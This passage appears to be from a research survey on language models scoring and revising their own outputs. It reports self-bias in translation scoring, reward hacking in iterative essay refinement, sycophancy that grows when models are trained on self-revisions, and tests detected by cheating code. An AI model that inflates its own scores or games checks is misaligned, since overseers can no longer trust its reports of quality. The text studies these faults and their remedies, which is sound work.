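A model may also judge its own writing too generously. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true one. They had six models translate, score their translations and revise them up to ten times, keeping a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. The scale ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. Judged against human ratings of translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 over the ten rounds and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. One graduate student supplied these ratings, but an automatic metric that uses reference translations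 agreed that quality had not improved. A separate metric did find that the text became more fluent.

One Yoruba sentence describes mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's draft translation said instead that rats had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but did not correct this error. The human score was −11 for both the draft and the second revision, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0. Using these two versions as a preference pair would teach a model to write "elaborated" but not to fix the mistranslation.

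To see whether style alone could raise the scores, the researchers had each model rewrite another system's translations in its own words. The rewritten translations were worse, but the models scored them more generously.

Sampling more answers and keeping the one the model scores highest can make the problem worse. Llama-2 7B's bias was 8.8 when it scored a single translation of each sentence, but 20.9 for the translations it picked as the best of 32. Picking the highest score favours the answers that the model overrates most, and training on them reinforces whatever the model overrates.

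### When the writer is also the judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 human-written college application essays five times each. Another copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores and advice after each edit. Three human raters scored every version against the same criteria the model used.

The model's scores rose well above the human ones, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the difference was smaller, and human scores rose again in the later rounds.

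Conversation history mattered a good deal. When a copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to those of the human raters. The writer and judge also diverged less from human opinion when they had different amounts of history. Giving the judge a fresh context is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough, because in the translation experiment the models received only the output of the previous step and their bias still grew.

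The problem also affects reasoning models. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B check and revise its solutions to hard mathematics problems for up to 20 rounds. The model's scores for its own solutions rose, but accuracy barely changed.

Nobody trained a model on the revisions in these experiments, so the errors affected only the conversations where they occurred. A model trained on those revisions would learn the errors. If the revision is always labelled the better answer, the label records only which text came later. A fault in the reviser's standards can then affect the whole dataset, with no human comparisons to expose it. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk in Constitutional AI by giving the reviser written principles and having people compare the trained models.

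### Training on self-revisions

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how training on such revisions affects a model. They first fine-tuned open models to have a known fault. Each model then drafted answers, reviewed them and wrote improved versions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those versions.

Revision increased sycophancy but reduced two other faults. The sycophancy test measured how often the model agreed with users who gave the wrong greatest common divisor of two numbers. Training on revised answers raised that rate by 7.8 points, while training on unrevised answers lowered it by 0.7 points. Revision reduced reward hacking, meaning tricks such as writing a program that detects its tests, by 10 or 12 points (the paper gives both figures). It also slightly reduced a broader tendency to give harmful advice.

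Africa and Mani suggest that training on a model's own outputs strengthens faults that take the same form every time and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, which a revision could easily leave in place, while the cheating answers varied much more. The comparison between revised and unrevised answers is not very precise, since the two versions ran on different sets of models and results varied widely between runs. The faults were also artificial. Even so, this comparison is the closest available test of whether self-revision can build a reviser's fault into a model.

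### Less variety, longer answers

Song and colleagues also repeated the process, fine-tuning Qwen-1.5 models on the accepted GSM8K answers after each round. The generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers measured variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. With each round, pass@k rose for small $k but fell for large $k$. The model was right more often on its first attempt, but it no longer found some right answers that it used to find occasionally. Training removes unusual but correct methods that the verifier rejects, and reinforces common mistakes that it accepts.

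Besides drifting in variety and accuracy, answers can get longer, as probably happened in SGPO's second round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites evidence that political bias grows over repeated rounds, even when researchers prevent the general loss of quality that can come from training on a model's own text.

### Tests and reference answers

Outside evidence is the best-supported remedy. When Song and colleagues replaced the model's judgement with the answer key, the loss of variety disappeared. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports similar results on an artificial task with an exact, free check. Pass@8 rose by 6.4 points and then 2.3 over two rounds of training on easier problems, and by 3.2 and then 3.9 on harder ones.

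Feedback can help without including the right answer. In the translation experiment, Xu, Zhu and colleagues tried a feedback model that used a reference translation to mark the location, type and severity of each error, but didn't supply the correction. With this feedback, all three models they tested kept improving. GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two revisions, raising the sentence's human score from −11 to −1.

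Wu and Raghunathan use reference solutions to train the verifier itself. As in SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra context, in this case the reference solution. The student learns to give the same criticism of an attempt without seeing that solution. With the trained verifier, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% on hard mathematics problems after 20 rounds, compared with 20.6% when it checked itself. The abstract's claim that accuracy roughly doubled holds only for the hardest problems. The gain was much larger on the hardest science questions, from 2.1% to 21.0%.

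Training the writer to revise, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised its first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the model criticised its own work. Self-criticism worked nearly as well here because bad advice could waste an attempt but couldn't earn a reward.

Tests can be useful even if they make some errors. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) cites one experiment in which reinforcement learning lost no more than two points with up to 15% of labels wrong, and another in which systematic verifier errors made training collapse. Self-bias is a systematic error, so it may do more harm than its size suggests.

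A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes planting errors in the reasoning of R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the planted error remained. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this faulty reasoning as training data.

### Other judges, human data and fewer rounds

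Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers often use a separate model to filter revisions. Stronger verifiers increased the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. But when Qwen-1.5-72B judged the 7B model's answers, variety fell as before, since the larger model also accepted some wrong answers. Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to select answers, and sycophancy still increased. A separate judge mainly helps with mistakes that the model writing the answers doesn't share with it. It can also accept wrong answers that look right, so *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends checking any improvement against evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is.

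Developers can also decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice based on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising everything cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal reasoning test, another model's classifier blocked the revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it's unclear from the records whether every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

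The evidence for keeping human preference data is indirect. Across the methods that Africa and Mani tried, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions that had already been through instruction and preference training. This supports doing such training before self-revision, but it doesn't show how much human data to mix in afterwards or whether the protection would last through many rounds. Some human comparisons are still worth keeping for evaluation, because human comparisons exposed the inflated essay scores.

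Limiting the number of revision rounds is easy, and two or three is a reasonable limit when a model judges its own outputs. Most of the human-rated improvement in GPT-3.5's essays came in the first round, and SRPO's score on Arena-Hard fell after its first revision. But with Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier, accuracy was still rising after 20 rounds.
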